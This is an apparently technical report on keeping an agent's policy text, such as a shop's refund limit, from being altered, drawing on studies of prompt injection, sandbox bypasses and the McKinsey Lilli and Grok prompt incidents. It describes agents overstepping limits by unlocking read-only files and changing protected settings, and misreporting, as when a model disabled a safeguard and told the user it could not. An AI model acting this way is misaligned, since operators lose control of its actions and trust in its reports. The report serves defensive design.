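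The shop must therefore choose how long a policy lasts. With yearly expiry, an intruder could keep an old limit in force for months, but finance staff wouldn't want to sign the same sentence every morning. The Update Framework solves this with separate keys. People use well-protected keys to sign lists of the approved files' hashes and sizes, and an automated process regularly signs a short-lived statement that identifies the latest set. The automated process needs its key on a connected computer, where it is easier to steal, but a thief with only that key could at most keep an old policy in use for longer, and couldn't approve a limit of $2,000.

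Strict version rules make mistakes harder to correct. If version 43 contains an error, the shop can't reinstall version 42, because the harness will reject it as a rollback. Lowering the minimum version would make the harness accept version 42, but also any other record numbered 42 or higher that the shop had since withdrawn. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) recommends republishing the old content under a new number. The text of version 42 becomes version 44, and the shop cancels any permissions issued under version 43.

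Marking an old policy as withdrawn isn't enough if the program that loads it ignores the mark. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested mem0, which stores memories for agents. When a new fact directly replaced an old one, mem0 attached an expiry marker to the old record, but retrieval could still return it. One test scenario involved a withdrawn policy to roll back a production system after any failure, which an agent might follow if it retrieved the record.

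A policy can also change during a conversation, after the harness has checked it. The shop could compare versions again just before each refund. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested a similar method, in which agents reread the current policy and their proposals then went through a version check. No wrong action went through in 240 trials, but 37 of the 120 actions that the current policy authorised also failed to go through. A shop with those results would turn away almost a third of the customers it meant to refund, so it would need a way to retry rejected requests under the new policy.

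### Where the keys sit

The hash, the message authentication code and the digital signature from the beginning of the report all detect the change to $2,000. They differ in what an intruder would have to gain access to in order to defeat them.

| | Pinned hash | Message authentication code | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the harness stores | The approved policy's hash | A secret key | A public key |
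| What the intruder needs | Write access to the stored hash | Read or write access to the key | The private key, or write access to the public key |
| How finance changes the limit | Has engineers update the harness | Uses a program that holds the key | Signs a new version |

A pinned hash, which engineers build into the harness, is underrated for a policy that rarely changes. There are no keys to lose, and it stops rollbacks without a version number because the harness accepts only one text. But every change to the limit requires a software release, which would be tiresome for a shop that adjusts the limit every month.

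A message authentication code makes changes easier, but the harness has to hold the secret key. An intruder who can briefly read the harness's memory can copy the key and use it to approve any limit. That risk is acceptable if one program both writes and checks the records, but it makes the method a poor fit for a policy that finance approves and a customer-facing server loads.

With a signature, the private key can stay on a device that never connects to the shop's servers. Automatic signing can undo this advantage. Peh's harness signs the shop's fixed instructions in advance, but it also labels each customer's message as untrusted and signs it on arrival, which requires a private key on the live server. Peh used one key for everything in the experiments, so anyone who stole it from the server could also have signed trusted instructions. Peh recommends separate keys for production. The Update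 Framework goes further and forbids automated online keys for any role that clients ultimately rely on when they install files.

Public keys need protection from replacement, even though they don't need to be secret. Before verifying a skill, developers download NVIDIA's root certificate, which contains the public key at the top of its chain of approvals. An intruder who swapped that certificate could make forged skills pass verification. The Update Framework requires software to come with its first trusted keys already installed, and uses those keys to sign a list of the others. Finance could then replace a lost key without anyone rebuilding the harness. The shop could also require signatures from several people.

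Signature and version checks don't help if an intruder can edit the harness, because deleting a check is easier than defeating it. The public key, the record of the highest version and the checking code must be stored where neither the intruder nor the agent can change them. If someone does change the program, hardware attestation could at least reveal it.

### Between the check and the model

If the harness verifies the policy file, closes it, and reopens it to build the prompt, an intruder can replace the file in between and get the altered policy into the prompt despite the successful check. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied it in agents, using 66 tasks in which an agent checks a file, an API response, or something similar that may change before the agent uses it. They rewrote prompts, monitored for changes, and merged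 pairs of tools so that checking and using happened in one step. Together, these measures reduced the share of runs with the flaw only from 12% to 8%.

A harness can do better because it doesn't have to leave the order of steps to a model. It can read the file into memory once, verify those bytes, and put the same bytes in the prompt. It also has to interpret them the same way at every step. If a record contained two version fields, the program that checks the version might read the first as 42, while the program that loads the text reads the second as 17. The simplest precaution is to reject any record with a duplicate field.

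The harness can also lose a correctly verified policy. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, studies what happens when a conversation outgrows the space available for it. That space is smaller than the figure a model's developer advertises:

B_effective = W_backend − T_fixed overhead − T_reserved output

Suppose the shop's model accepts 32,000 tokens. If fixed instructions, tool definitions and the latest request take up 9,000, and the harness reserves 4,000 for the answer, 19,000 remain. A refund rule placed among the ordinary messages must share that space with order records and complaints. The harness may drop the rule to make room, or shorten it to "check large refunds with staff", which omits the $200 threshold. It may also keep the wording but lose the record of which orders the rule covers.

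Santos-Grueiro simulated five kinds of agent harness. Cutting off old text or summarising it failed to preserve the policy in 7 of 10 tests with moderate overflow and in all 10 with severe overflow. Reinserting the exact policy each time preserved it in every test. These figures don't measure how often working agents lose their rules, because the experiments created the overflow deliberately. Losing a rule also doesn't always lead to harm. In a separate test of behaviour, Santos-Grueiro recorded no unsafe proposals in 90 trials. Still, a harness can prevent the loss with little effort by reserving space for the complete policy, inserting the verified text before every call to the model, and stopping if it doesn't fit.

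### Tags that only the model reads

Some designs put evidence of authenticity in the prompt. Peh wraps each passage in tags that give its type, source and level of trust, along with an 88-character signature. Software outside the model verifies the signatures and rejects the whole prompt if one fails. It can then remove the signatures, because the model doesn't need them. A language model can hardly distinguish a valid signature from 88 random characters, and if it outputs a claim to have verified one, it is generating likely text rather than reporting the result of a check.

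Peh tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on restaurant reviews, some of which told the model to award an absurd rating. The planted instructions succeeded in 260 of 300 attempts on plain prompts and in none of 300 on tagged ones. The tagged prompts also included a warning never to follow instructions in untrusted passages, so the models may have responded to the warning, the tags or both. They can't have responded to whether the signatures were valid. Only one further test provides evidence about signatures. In that test, a review contained a forged tag marked as trusted, and the outside software rejected it before the model saw anything.

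Security specialists from companies including Google, Meta and Cisco contributed to the A2AS framework. In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) put a short hash in the tags around messages from users and tools. They compare the hash to the codes that authenticate requests between web services. Engineers decide whether their code rejects a message with an incorrect hash. If it doesn't, the tag doesn't authenticate the message, because a customer could type one with any digits.

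The check needs a tag computed with a secret key that stays outside the prompt. Anyone can compute an ordinary hash, so a customer could attach a correct one to a forged message. The framework's examples also use only eight hexadecimal digits, which allows about 4.3 billion values. Without a secret key, a single graphics card could try that many texts in seconds and find a forgery with the same tag as a genuine message.

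More importantly for the shop, the policy block in those examples has no hash. A2AS places its policies and its warnings about untrusted text in the model's input and relies on the model's reasoning to apply them. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models vary in how well they do this, and that small ones may lack the ability. But the framework also includes a separate component that restricts an agent's tools in code, which would protect the shop even if the model misread every tag.

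*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) makes the opposite assumption, that an attacker may succeed in misleading the model. A short block attached to each user's message lists the user's current permissions. The model can generate any tool call, but the server checks the call against those permissions before executing it. If a customer's session permits only order lookups, code blocks a $450 refund regardless of what the model has read or concluded. This is a far better use of a tag, because the decision doesn't depend on the model detecting the tag.

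Chan's way of authenticating the block is less convincing. The block contains the permissions and a public key, and the server checks whether that key matches a private key it holds for those permissions. A match shows that the key and the permissions belong together, but not that this customer should have them now. Unless the server also ties them to a person and a time, someone who had seen a block with higher permissions could copy it. An ordinary signature over the permissions, the customer's identity and an expiry time would fix this. Chan also has the user's device determine the permissions, but here that device belongs to the customer, so the shop should set them on its own server.

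### Derived prompts and added restrictions

An agent often writes instructions for itself or for other agents. A request to settle a complaint might lead it to write one prompt to look up an order and another to issue a refund. Signing the original policy doesn't protect these later prompts, because the model writes them during the task. A misleading note in the order may have influenced them.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, give every prompt a signed record of its origin:

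P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

The signature σ covers the other fields. Each derived prompt also carries the signatures of its parent and of the original request, so a program can check where it came from. The policy has three parts: allowed resources A, denied resources D, and constraints C, such as a spending limit. When an agent derives a new prompt, code combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation:

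A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org

D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org

C_child = the most restrictive of C_parent, C_tool and C_org

Suppose the original request allows access to orders and payments, with refunds of up to $200. The payment tool allows only payments, up to $1,000. The company allows orders, payments and stock records, up to $500, but denies access to passwords. The derived prompt can then use only payments, up to $200, and can't access passwords. If the model writes "the limit is now $2,000" in the prompt's text, the limit stays at $200. A checkpoint at the payment tool works out the combined policy again and blocks any refund above that.

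It follows that permissions can never grow along a chain of prompts. If π(P) is the set of actions that P permits, then

π(Pⱼ) ⊆ π(Pᵢ) whenever Pⱼ comes later in the chain than Pᵢ

The proof takes one line, because intersecting one set with another can't add anything to it. Only a new original policy can raise the limit, which is what the shop wants.

The theorem covers lists, patterns and numbers that code can compare, but not the text, which is the part the model reads. To check the text, a program would have to decide whether a new sentence only adds restrictions to an old one. Santos-Grueiro offers a usable definition, in which a rewritten rule is sound if it permits nothing that the original forbids. Some cases are easy, such as "Refunds above $150 need approval from a member of staff", which is stricter than the shop's rule. But a sentence that allows approval by "a member of staff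 or a delivery partner" is looser unless delivery partners count as staff, and no program can find that out from the two sentences. If the new rule adds that staff should reply within an hour, whether the rule is sound depends on whether a refund may go ahead when nobody replies, and two careful readers could disagree about that.

Two sentences that people consider equivalent may also lead a model to different decisions, as Weng and colleagues found when they reworded policies. A language model can give a useful opinion on whether a new rule is looser than an old one, but it can't guarantee the answer the way set intersection can for lists.

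Formal languages make the question answerable, though not always easy. *Agenra* (2026) describes a policy language for agents and a checker that compares an old policy with its revision. One revision raised a quota of free messages from five to ten. With two kinds of message, the old policy permitted 63 sequences and the new one permitted 2,047, including all of the original 63, so the revision only loosened the policy. Another revision, which also looked like a loosening, raised the number of permitted short sequences from 11 to 15 but excluded one of the original 11, so the checker did not certify the change. Human reviewers might easily miss such an exclusion, even when reading a formal policy. The language's expressiveness must also be limited, because no algorithm can make this comparison for arbitrary programs.

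Rajagopalan and Rao check the text by having a language model score how far a derived prompt has drifted from the original request. They rightly describe this layer as advisory. They also emphasise that the score is deterministic, but a deterministic score can still be wrong.

They report detecting every attack across six categories with no false alarms, but leave the full details of the evaluation to later appendices. One of their examples shows how the structured part can also fail. They say that a rule denying any resource that matches \*credential\* blocks a file named cred.txt, but an ordinary wildcard match would let that file through because its name doesn't contain "credential". The proof guarantees that a denial passes to every later prompt, but not that the pattern covers everything its author intended.

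The shop can avoid part of this problem by writing its limit twice in the same signed record, once as the number 200 for the code that checks payments and once as a sentence the model can use to explain the rule to customers. If a derived prompt garbles the sentence, the code still enforces the limit of 200.

### Forged records and valid credentials

Leong tested a checker of this general kind in a sandbox where agents could delete real files. It checks memory records before the model receives them and each deletion before the tool carries it out. The revised study, from October 2026, covers nine scenarios, each run 50 times on each of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 1,350 trials.

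Five scenarios tested the memory check. The records had a code made with the wrong key, altered content, a timestamp 400 seconds old when the limit was 300, a single-use number that the checker had already seen, or no code at all. These were the 750 records that the checker rejected, all before calling a model. (Leong calls the codes signatures, but they are message authentication codes.)

In the other 600 trials, the model received a record or request and could try to delete files. When the harness issued a token, which the model never saw, the token limited deletions to one folder. No file outside that limit was deleted in any trial. Models tried 34 times to delete something through a symbolic link, an entry inside the permitted folder that points somewhere else. Comparing path names would have allowed all 34 attempts. The checker blocked them because it followed each link to its real destination,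 a detail that a hurried programmer could easily get wrong.

Because the checks are deterministic, Leong calls this a test of functional correctness, not an estimate of robustness. The 750 attempts covered only five kinds of attack. Leong did not test others that a real attacker might use, such as stealing the key, exploiting a race between two requests, or finding a record that two programs interpret differently.

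A separate set of attacks did find a flaw in the code. The checker accepted a record dated 600 seconds in the future because the record's age was negative and therefore below the limit. Only someone with the signing key could have exploited this, and Leong fixed it. But only 33 of the 473 cases in that set exercised the checking code, so finding just one flaw isn't very reassuring. The checker also examines each record separately, so it can't detect a deleted record. The signed list of versions that The Update Framework uses against mix-and-match attacks would also reveal a missing policy.

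The results were very different when the credentials were valid. In 42 trials, a legitimate program had signed a record containing an attacker's request, and the harness held a genuine token for the folder named in the request. The models deleted files in that folder in 31 of the trials. The checks worked correctly, since the record was authentic and the token allowed the deletion. In a later run that allowed longer answers, the number rose to 36, because one model had previously run out of space before finishing its tool calls. Chan acknowledges the same limit in Encrypted Prompt, where an attacker can still induce any action that the current permissions allow.

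The refund agent has the same weakness below its limit. Suppose an order note leads it to refund $180 for a coffee machine that works. The policy is genuine, current and intended for this agent, and it requires approval only above $200, so every check passes. Signing also doesn't show whether $200 is a sensible limit. If the head of finance types an extra zero and signs the policy, the harness will enforce a limit of $2,000. For this reason, Rajagopalan and Rao regard writing good policies as their system's biggest limitation.

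A signature on one text also does not control what the model does with the text around it. Leong notes that signing memory records does not detect forged tool outputs, so the check has to cover every channel that brings in outside text. Even removing a forgery may not be enough. Leong gave 37 models prepared conversations with planted instructions, then replaced the planted text with a notice that verification had failed. The models' average rate of making the forbidden call fell from 45.2% to 2.5%. But in one scenario GPT-4.1-mini still made the call every time, because the remaining harmless messages ended with a request to proceed with scheduled maintenance.

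## Storing policy where the agent cannot write

The public key, the record of accepted versions and the code that checks signatures are files, and many agents have tools that write files. The shop therefore has to decide where to store these files and the policy itself, and which accounts may change them.

"Read-only" has a definite meaning only relative to a particular writer. The head of finance has to be able to change the limit, and the agent must not. Let load(s) be the policy text that the harness would load if the system's files, settings and permissions were in state s. Let R(a) be all the states that a writer a could bring about from the current state s₀, using the tools and permissions it has or can give itself. The policy is read-only relative to a if

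load(s) = load(s₀) for every s in R(a)

Storing policy where the agent cannot write is stricter than marking the policy file as read-only, because the agent must also be unable to change the setting that names the file, the folder that contains it and the permission that protects it.

An operator can try to keep an agent from changing its policy in several ways:

| Protection | What stops the agent | What defeats it |
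|---|---|---|
| A request in the prompt | The model's compliance | A task that the wording doesn't cover |
| A read-only flag on a file the agent's account owns | An error message | The same account can clear the flag |
| A check inside one tool | Code in that tool | Another tool that can write the file, such as a shell |
| A file owned by another account, or mounted read-only | The operating system | Administrator rights on the machine |
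| Policy held on another machine | That machine's access controls | A stolen login, or a harness that doesn't apply the policy |

### Prompt prohibitions and a check inside one tool

Hossain and Mahmud compared prompts with a check in code. They used Dispach, a program for running agents that gives each agent a tool for editing its own configuration. Agents were not allowed to change six settings, including the folders the agent may write to, the people who may message it, and the network address where others can reach it.

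The experiment used 18 requests, all of which gave the agent permission to change its settings. Six described a goal that the agent could reach most easily by changing a protected setting, six named the protected change, and six asked for legitimate changes. In one of the first six, the owner wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi. Without protection, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the agent to the local network in 5 of 6 runs by changing a setting the owner had never mentioned.

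The 25 changes that the model saved in 72 unprotected runs came from both kinds of request. This is how the prohibitions and the check affected them:

| Protection | Saved when the request described a goal | Saved when the request named the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt listing the protected settings by name | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt describing the forbidden effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
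| Both prompts | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Check inside the tool | 0 of 36 (3 attempted) | 0 of 36 (23 attempted) |

Each prompt worked only for requests phrased in its own vocabulary. If the shop's prompt said never to change `refund_limit`, the agent might refuse a manager who asked it to raise `refund_limit`, but not one who asked it to clear Saturday's queue without phoning anybody. Combining the prompts helped but still let some changes through. The test used only six wordings of each kind, so the exact percentages could easily differ for other requests, but the pattern is clear. An operator who tested a prohibition only with requests that repeat its terms would be misled about how well it works.

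The check, which Hossain and Mahmud call a containment floor, is code in the configuration tool that blocks protected changes. It blocks them even when the owner asks for one in the conversation, because the tool can't distinguish the owner from a stranger whose message reached the agent. An owner who wants to loosen a limit has to edit the file directly. Across two models and two versions of the tool, the models attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 runs, and none was saved.

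The number of attempts matters because a safeguard can score perfectly without ever doing anything:

share of runs with a saved change = share with an attempt × share of those attempts that succeed

If the model never attempts a change, the test will count zero changes even if the check is broken. Hossain and Mahmud found this problem in another of their tests, which exposed agents to six hostile web pages. No harmful action went through in three runs, but no model had attempted one, so the runs did not test the safeguard.

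The researchers counted attempts by reading the instructions sent to the tool, and counted saved changes by checking the file. The model's replies would have been less reliable. In one run with both prompts, the model switched off a safeguard and then told the user it couldn't do so. They also confirmed beforehand that each protected change would succeed without the check, so that they wouldn't mistake a technical failure for restraint.

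Harder requests didn't get past the check either. Some avoided naming the settings, some hid a protected setting inside a larger change, and some pressed the agent again after it refused. The model saved a protected change in 31 of 51 runs without protection. With the check, it attempted a protected change in 33 of 98 runs but never saved one.

The zeros are unsurprising because the check is ordinary code. Its weakness is its coverage. By October 2026, the list had grown from six settings to nine categories, now including the address of the company that supplies the model, so even people who study this problem left things out of their first list. The tool handles omissions sensibly by refusing to change any setting that developers haven't explicitly made editable.

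The guarantee fails if the agent has a shell, which runs any command the agent types. The configuration is an ordinary file, and the check runs only when the agent uses the configuration tool, so an agent with a shell can rewrite the file without triggering the check. Hossain and Mahmud therefore say that a deployment relying on the check must not give the agent a shell. The operator also has to prevent the agent from enabling one, because the check treats that as an ordinary change. In all five valid runs in which a user told the agent to stop refusing commands, the model added a rule permitting the shell.

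Many coding agents have the same gap. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of them, restrictions on the agent's built-in file tools didn't apply to its shell. In 38, the model ignored an explicit instruction. Because people post reports when something goes wrong, these counts don't show how often such failures happen, only that they happen outside experiments. In its guidance on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the University of Vermont also warns that restricting access to a file through either the file tools or the shell doesn't automatically restrict the other.

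### A read-only flag that the agent can clear

On most systems, the account that owns a file can also change its permissions. If the agent runs under that account, marking the policy file read-only prevents accidental edits, but the agent can still use the shell to make the file writable and change it.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested how coding agents respond to a read-only flag. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro continue each one. An auditor model played the user and wrote the tool results. It asked for a feature that required editing a particular file, then returned an error indicating that the file was read-only. The agent tried to get round the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model.

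An agent could reasonably treat the error as a fault to repair, since nobody had told it to leave the file alone. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped taking such steps completely, but Kimi K3 still took them in 13 sessions. In one, it called the rule a hard constraint and then concluded that it needed to work around it.

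The written rule worked much better here than the prompts in Hossain and Mahmud's study, probably because it described exactly what the agent encountered, a read-only file, whatever the user had asked for. This suggests that a shop's prohibition should name the obstacle the agent will meet as well as the requests it might receive. The shop would still need something stronger than a written rule for a model like Kimi K3.

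These figures don't measure how well read-only flags protect policy. The task required changing the files, which were source code, whereas a refund agent can answer a complaint without editing its refund limit. Because the auditor simulated the tools' results, no agent changed a real file, and a real system might have blocked some of the attempts. A person who reviewed ten of the verdicts agreed with the judging model on all eight that were clear enough to decide.

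The study shows that an error message is weak evidence of protection. In one session, GPT-5.6 Terra identified the file's lock as deliberate, unlocked the file anyway, and did not tell the user. An operator who relied on the agent's account of its work would have had no reason to inspect the file.

### Files owned by another account

The operating system can stop an agent from changing its policy, whichever tool the agent uses. Suppose the refund agent runs under an account called `refund-agent`, and the policy file belongs to `policy-admin`. When a file tool, shell or script running as `refund-agent` tries to open the file for writing, the operating system checks the account against the file's permissions and refuses. A read-only mount, which makes a folder available inside a container without allowing changes, has the same effect as long as the agent can't remount the folder.

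Developers usually run coding agents under their own accounts, so their companies have to store policy somewhere those accounts can't write. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a policy file in a system directory, such as `/etc/claude-code` on Linux. Its values override the developer's own settings, except that some stricter personal settings still apply. OpenAI's Codex has a similar file in `/etc/codex`. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session, so a limit set as a default gives little protection. Snowflake's coding agent CoCo also reads its policy from a system directory, and Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* specifies that only an administrator can write there.

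Companies can use these mechanisms for policy text as well as technical settings. Claude Code accepts instructions for the model in its managed settings. Codex lets administrators replace part of the written policy that a reviewing model applies when the agent requests approval. The administrators' text takes precedence over the developer's version.

A policy file in a system directory can still be vulnerable to tampering. *CVE-2026-35603*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in how Claude Code loaded its managed settings on Windows. The program looked in a folder that didn't exist by default, inside a parent folder where ordinary accounts could create folders. Anyone with an account on a shared computer could create the folder and supply a policy that Claude Code would load for every user. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.75, and current versions no longer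 read that location. Codex keeps its Windows requirements file under the same parent folder, so administrators should check who owns the Codex folder and who can write to it.

Protecting one file also isn't enough if the harness combines it with others. Claude Code merges some lists from several files, so a developer can add permitted actions without changing the company's entries. Administrators can turn on a setting that accepts only their permission rules, but Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* notes that the list of commands exempt from the sandbox has no such setting. In the definition above, load(s) has to include every file that affects the final policy.

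That sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on commands and any programs they start. By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can write only in the current project's folder. Claude Code also checks each command against permission rules before running it, but a harmless-looking command may do more than its name suggests. The sandbox limits what the program can write while it runs.

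Both products also protect some files inside the project, where the agent needs to work. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's usual sandbox makes the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders and everything in them read-only, though it protects the last two only if they already exist. Other files in the project stay writable, including any instructions a developer has stored next to the code. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* describes a separate sandbox program that blocks writes to the project's agent definitions, commands and shell startup files, among others.

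Sandboxes can also be off when an operator assumes they are on. Codex has a full-access mode that runs without a sandbox. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, by default the program shows a warning and runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can ask the user for approval to run it outside. Administrators can disable this option and make Claude Code refuse to start without a sandbox. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, three made the sandbox optional, two enabled it but offered to rerun failed commands without it, and one had none.

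None of these designs protects the policy from someone with administrator rights. Anthropic points out that a developer who administers the machine can edit the managed policy. An agent that obtained the same rights could too. Companies can have their device-management software restore the file regularly, which limits how long a changed policy applies but doesn't prevent the change.

### Policy on another machine

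If the approved policy is stored on a server where the agent's accounts can't write, controlling the agent's machine isn't enough to change the policy. Claude Code can fetch policy from Anthropic's servers at startup and every hour during a session. It keeps a local copy, but an edit to that copy lasts only until the next successful fetch.

The program that applies the policy still runs on the developer's machine. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* therefore calls the mechanism "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and notes that users of unmanaged devices can bypass it without administrator rights. Anthropic considers a protected local file stronger on company-managed devices. So a policy on a remote server can be less secure than one on the developer's machine, depending on who controls the program that reads it.

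Fetching policy also means deciding what happens when the server is unavailable. Codex uses a valid signed local copy if it has one, and otherwise continues without the cloud policy. Claude Code by default continues with its last copy, or without any server policy if it has never fetched one, though Anthropic can require the policy for some business accounts. Administrators can instead make Claude Code exit whenever the fetch fails. That setting makes sense for a limit on payments, but a network fault can then stop everyone's work.

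The same choice arises with local files. Claude Code refuses to start if its managed policy file is malformed, but it runs without that policy if the file is missing. It also runs without the policy if the operating system won't let it read the file and no other administrator policy applies. An administrator who restricts read access too tightly could therefore disable the policy by accident, so administrators should confirm on each type of machine that the policy has loaded.

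The shop can avoid much of this for the refund limit by storing the limit on the payment server and checking refunds against it there. Then, even if the agent rewrote every file on its own machine, it couldn't issue an unapproved refund of $450. The shop can't do the same for a rule about being polite to customers, because the model has to read and apply that rule itself.

### The prompts behind McKinsey's Lilli

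McKinsey's internal assistant, Lilli, shows what can happen when policy text has no protection of its own. In February 2026, the security company CodeWall pointed an autonomous agent at the platform. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found a flaw that let it send commands to Lilli's database without logging in. Within two hours, the agent could read and write the whole production database, including the system prompts. CodeWall concluded that an attacker could have rewritten the prompts without changing any code.

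The flaw was a SQL injection, in which a program runs part of a user's input as a database command. It was unrelated to language models, so training a model in the instruction hierarchy would not have helped.

CodeWall did not report rewriting any prompts and said it had limited its tests to confirming the flaws. It notified McKinsey on 1 March, verified the next day that McKinsey had closed the exposed access points, and published its account on 9 March. McKinsey told The Stack that it had fixed the problem within hours. It also said that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement didn't address whether anyone could have changed the prompts.

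CodeWall counted "95 configs across 12 model types", which included both prompts and model settings, and said separately that the prompts were in the writable database. The widely repeated figure of "95 writable system prompts" should be treated with caution because it came from a security director at another company, whom The Stack quoted, and not from CodeWall.

CodeWall also didn't publish the exact inputs it used. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that outsiders therefore can't confirm every count or step, although the public record supports the general kind of failure. Security analyst Edward Kiledjian, cited in The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, thinks CodeWall probably found a serious flaw but overstated what it had demonstrated. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it had a commercial reason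 to make the case sound dramatic, but its founder told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before publication.

If CodeWall's description is right, some ways of storing the prompts would have stopped a silent rewrite through this flaw and others wouldn't:

| Storage design | Effect on a rewrite through the database |
|---|---|
| A permission check on the page where staff edit prompts | None, because the flaw bypasses the page |
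| An edit history in the same database | Little, because the intruder could alter the history too |
| A database account that can read prompts but not write them | Blocks it, if the vulnerable program uses that account |
| Read-only files installed with the program | Blocks it, if database access gives no way to write files |
| A separate prompt service with its own login | Blocks it, unless the database contains that login |
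| A signature that the harness checks when loading | Allows the edit but rejects the altered text |
| A record of changes on another machine | Allows the edit but leaves evidence of it |

The separate database account would probably have been the easiest change. A program that answers employees' questions has to read the prompts but doesn't need to edit them, so the page where administrators edit prompts can use a different account. D'Angelo similarly distinguishes prompts stored as ordinary changeable rows from prompts managed as controlled configuration.

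The check on the editing page would have failed for the same reason that Hossain and Mahmud's check fails when an agent has a shell. Each covers one way of writing the data but leaves another open.

### Agents that have to learn

Making all of an agent's files read-only would be the simplest way to protect them, but then the agent couldn't save what it learns. A refund agent may need to record that a certain coffee machine often arrives with a cracked lid, or improve its instructions for warranty returns. Too much restriction can also weaken security. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a sandbox blocked legitimate work or failed to prevent harm within its limits. They found that repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox lead users to turn it off.

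Hossain and Mahmud separate settings by what they control. Their agent can change its abilities, such as its schedules and most of its tools, but not where it may act, who may reach it, or the safeguards that enforce those limits. The restriction did little to hinder legitimate changes in their tests. The frontier model completed 22 of 35 with the check and 21 of 36 without protection. Both rates were low for other reasons, such as the model looking for a scheduling tool instead of the setting it needed.

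The shop could divide its files in the same way. The agent would write its notes on products and past disputes in one folder. The refund limit, the list of people who can approve refunds and the harness's settings would go in a second folder owned by a different account. If the current memory file mixes notes with rules, someone has to separate them first, because file permissions usually apply to a whole file rather than to individual sentences.

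Separate folders don't stop the model from treating a note about a "new limit" as a rule, so the harness should load notes in a role that ranks below the policy. The payment server should also check the amount regardless of what the notes contain.

Skills are harder to classify because they contain both useful methods and instructions that the model will follow. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes freezing every skill when a session begins. A designated approver must decide on any change the agent proposes, and the system records the decision with hashes of the old and new versions. An approved change creates a new skill, which the operator must verify before the next session. An agent that discovers a better way to handle warranty returns therefore can't use it as a skill until a later session.

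The delay prevents an agent from passing a review and then rewriting the reviewed instructions in the same session. But reviews take time, and Metere warns that people asked to approve too many requests start approving them automatically. Under this design, skills that have passed more thorough checks need fewer approvals while they run. When software can make a decision, a program applies rules from a file the model can't reach. Metere doesn't measure how well the design works, so it isn't yet clear how much reviewing a busy operator would have to do.

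Zhong and colleagues take a more permissive approach in YoloFS, a file system for agents. The agent can edit files as usual, but YoloFS keeps the changes in a temporary layer and applies them to the original files only if the user accepts them. The agent can also see what each command changed and undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and needed less input from users.

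Holding the agent's edits in a temporary layer until a person approves them suits notes and draft skills better than the refund limit. A person reviewing 40 changed files could miss an extra zero in the limit. If the policy file has a separate owner and the agent cannot write to it, that change never reaches the review. With a temporary layer, the harness also has to read policy from the accepted files, or an edit could take effect before anyone approves it.

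The agent can still suggest a different limit. It could write the suggestion and its reasons in a file that the harness never loads as policy, and leave the change to an employee with edit rights.

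## Edits by people and processes allowed to change the policy

An insider edit is a policy change made by a person or process with legitimate access to the policy. Someone at the shop has to be able to change the refund limit, for example, and that person can get past most of the defences described so far without attacking anything. File permissions allow the change, the signature is genuine because the person holds a key, and the model follows the new text because it arrives under the right label.

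Whether an insider edit is authorised depends on the operator's own rules. Suppose those rules name a group G of approvers and require k of them to agree. If person a wrote the new text, and S is the set of people who approved exactly that text before it took effect, the change is authorised if

|S ∩ (G ∖ {a})| ≥ k

The author doesn't count as an approver, and neither does someone who approved an earlier draft. At the shop, G might contain the heads of finance, customer support and security, with k = 2.

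Insider edits can go wrong in three ways. An employee can skip review and save a limit of $2,000 into the live prompt. Reviewers can miss an extra zero in a long rewrite meant to make the agent more polite, and approve it. Or the shop's owner can order the approvers to sign a prompt that instructs the agent to reject valid warranty claims. Only the edit that skips review is unauthorised under the definition, so a control that blocks every unauthorised edit can still let through a mistake or a bad order.

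### The Grok edits of February and May 2025

In February 2025, users noticed that the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that Musk wasn't involved and that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out.

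Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should because xAI let users see the prompt. Letting users see it did expose the edit, but nothing had prevented one employee from changing what Grok told the public.

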